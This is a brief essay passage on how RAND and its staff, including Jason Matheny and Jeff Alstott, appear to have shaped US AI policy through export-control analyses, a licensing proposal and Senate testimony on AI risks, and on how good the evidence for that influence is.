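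Think tanks can have influence too. The Washington Examiner reports that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action. This is weak evidence because leaders often tell their staff that their work matters, but Matheny did make a specific claim about how the analyses were used.

An expert can also work in government first and speak from outside later. Jeff Alstott worked in the Biden White House before he joined RAND. In 2023 he wrote a proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. That September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI's existential risks. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney's words suggest he was already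 frightened. No one can say how much Alstott's time in the White House helped him get heard.
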